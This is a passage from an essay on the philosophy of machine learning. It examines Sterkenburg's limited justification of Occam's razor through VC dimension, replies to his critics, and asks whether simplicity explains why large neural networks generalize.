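The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that VC dimension can disagree with the usual idea of simplicity. A family of sine curves with one parameter looks simple, yet its VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg replies that people have conflicting intuitions about this family. One can equally call it extremely complex because it can fit so many data sets. He argues that a justification for preferring low VC dimension justifies preferring one kind of simplicity, without claiming that VC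 dimension is the only sensible measure.

He justifies that preference as a means to an end. Someone with background knowledge about a problem wants a method guaranteed to find nearly the best function compatible with that knowledge. A method can guarantee this for every distribution only if the class of functions has a finite VC dimension, and a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. It therefore makes sense to express the background knowledge as a class with as low a VC dimension as the knowledge allows.

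This advice is useful only if background knowledge limits it. A class with a single function has a VC dimension of zero and a very strong guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn. Someone who knows too little to choose a small class can use structural risk minimization instead. The argument does not depend on the world being simple or on a smaller class being more likely to contain a good function.

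### Objections to the limited razor

Domingos bases his main objection on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method succeeds on every problem. He argues that for every domain where the simpler model predicts better, there is another where the more complex one does. He adds that the theory does not help us decide which small class to choose. Under the theory, we are assured of good predictions only if we choose a small class in advance and "by good fortune" one of its members fits the data. Sterkenburg accepts both points. With his razor, he claims only that simple classes allow stronger guarantees of finding their own best member, not that they predict best.

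In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues presented a theorem about short hypotheses as support for Occam's razor. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann constructed an "Anti-Occam" method that chooses from a small set of hypotheses with long descriptions, and showed that it has a parallel guarantee. His result refutes the claim that the theorem favours short hypotheses as such, but not Sterkenburg's argument, which concerns the class of hypotheses.

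The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks a razor should help us find the true theory, not just predict accurately. He points out that people act on their theories, and their actions can change the distribution that produced the data. He also thinks that, unlike the usual account of overfitting, the case for simplicity should not depend on noise. Sterkenburg considers these fair concerns about the scope of learning theory, and his argument applies only to problems that fit its assumptions.

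According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, John Norton and Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues also hold that a preference for simplicity depends on a factual assumption that simpler models are more accurate in the domain at hand. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree, replying that the theorems behind the preference do not require this assumption.

The reply is correct about the generalization gap, but a small gap does not guarantee a low error. With 10,000 examples, a class with h = 11 has an allowed gap of 0.10 for any data distribution. If the best function in the class has a true risk of 0.40, every function in it will probably have a training error of at least 0.30. The theorem ensures that we would notice this failure, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues concede, only facts about the domain can explain why a function in the class has a low true risk. Norton's point therefore still applies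 to anyone who uses simplicity to explain why a model predicts accurately.

### Simplicity as a property of a single model

In many explanations of why large networks generalize, including that of Belkin and colleagues, training selects one simple function from the many that fit the data exactly.

In their August 2026 paper, Sterkenburg and colleagues divide such explanations into three steps. First, training tends to produce some exact fits rather than others. Second, the researcher interprets this tendency as a preference for simplicity, defined by small weights, smoothness or a short description. Third, the researcher assumes that simpler functions predict better. For linear models, the first step has mathematical support, since gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the third step, and that the word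 "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological principle.

The least-squares example with more features than data points supports their objection in the case of small norms, since the norm of the fit kept falling while its error rose. Margin bounds use the size of the weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that these bounds use it to pick out a class of functions and are usually vacuous for models that fit their training data exactly.

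Description-length bounds are a more serious challenge, because they give each function its own guarantee. The paper replies, as it did to Wilson, that the bounds are tight only if the data suit the chosen code, so the theorem is not a full explanation by itself.

This answer is weaker than it seems, because the VC bound depends on the data in the same way. It is low only if some function in the chosen class fits them. Both theorems hold whether or not there is a good fit, and we can check for one afterwards. For example, the earlier ceiling of 22% on the true risk of a network described in 4,000 bits holds without assuming that the data are simple. We need such an assumption only to explain why so short a description was possible.

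The authors have a stronger case when they deny that the theorem rewards simplicity as such. At most 2^C functions can have descriptions of C bits or fewer, so the class of these functions has a VC dimension of at most C. The guarantee holds because few functions can have short descriptions, whichever functions those are. Someone could assign a one-bit description to one particular setting of a network's million weights. For 50,000 examples, the formula's limit on that network's gap would then be only 0.006. The guarantee would be valid only if the person had chosen those weights before seeing the data, and weights chosen that way would almost certainly fit the data badly.

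Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for models that fit noisy data exactly, because the gap cannot be smaller than the noise rate, but this only limits how small a bound can be. If 10% of binary labels are wrong at random, no valid bound on the gap can be below 0.10, but a bound of 0.20 would still guarantee an error rate well below the 50% expected from guessing.

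They consider several ways to justify the assumption that simple functions predict well. One is that the world itself is simple, but they find this claim too strong to explain much. Another is that the people who collect and organize data may produce data sets with simple patterns. A third is to look for a separate explanation in each field, as Robert Batterman and James Woodward do for photographs, whose statistics follow regular patterns across scales that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the built-in bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. If they are right, a bias toward simple functions is useful in some fields and harmful in others, which a general version of Occam's razor could not explain.

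### Parsimony in scientific practice

Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) reports the view of Dubova and colleagues that "parsimony and complexity are complementary tools" and describes some of their examples from scientific practice. Simple models of live brain scans often indicate that activity is swinging back and forth when it is changing slowly. A model of a new drug's effects that leaves out the patient's age may predict poorly who will respond.

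In both cases, the simple model fails because it cannot express the true pattern, not because it fits noise. Sterkenburg's limited razor allows for this. A researcher with good reason to think age matters should include it, even though this enlarges the class.

Climate forecasters combine dozens of models from different laboratories, some of which contradict one another, and the combination predicts better than a single simple model would. The combination has far more parameters than any of its members. But if it is a plain average, its effective number of parameters is the average of theirs, however many models it includes.
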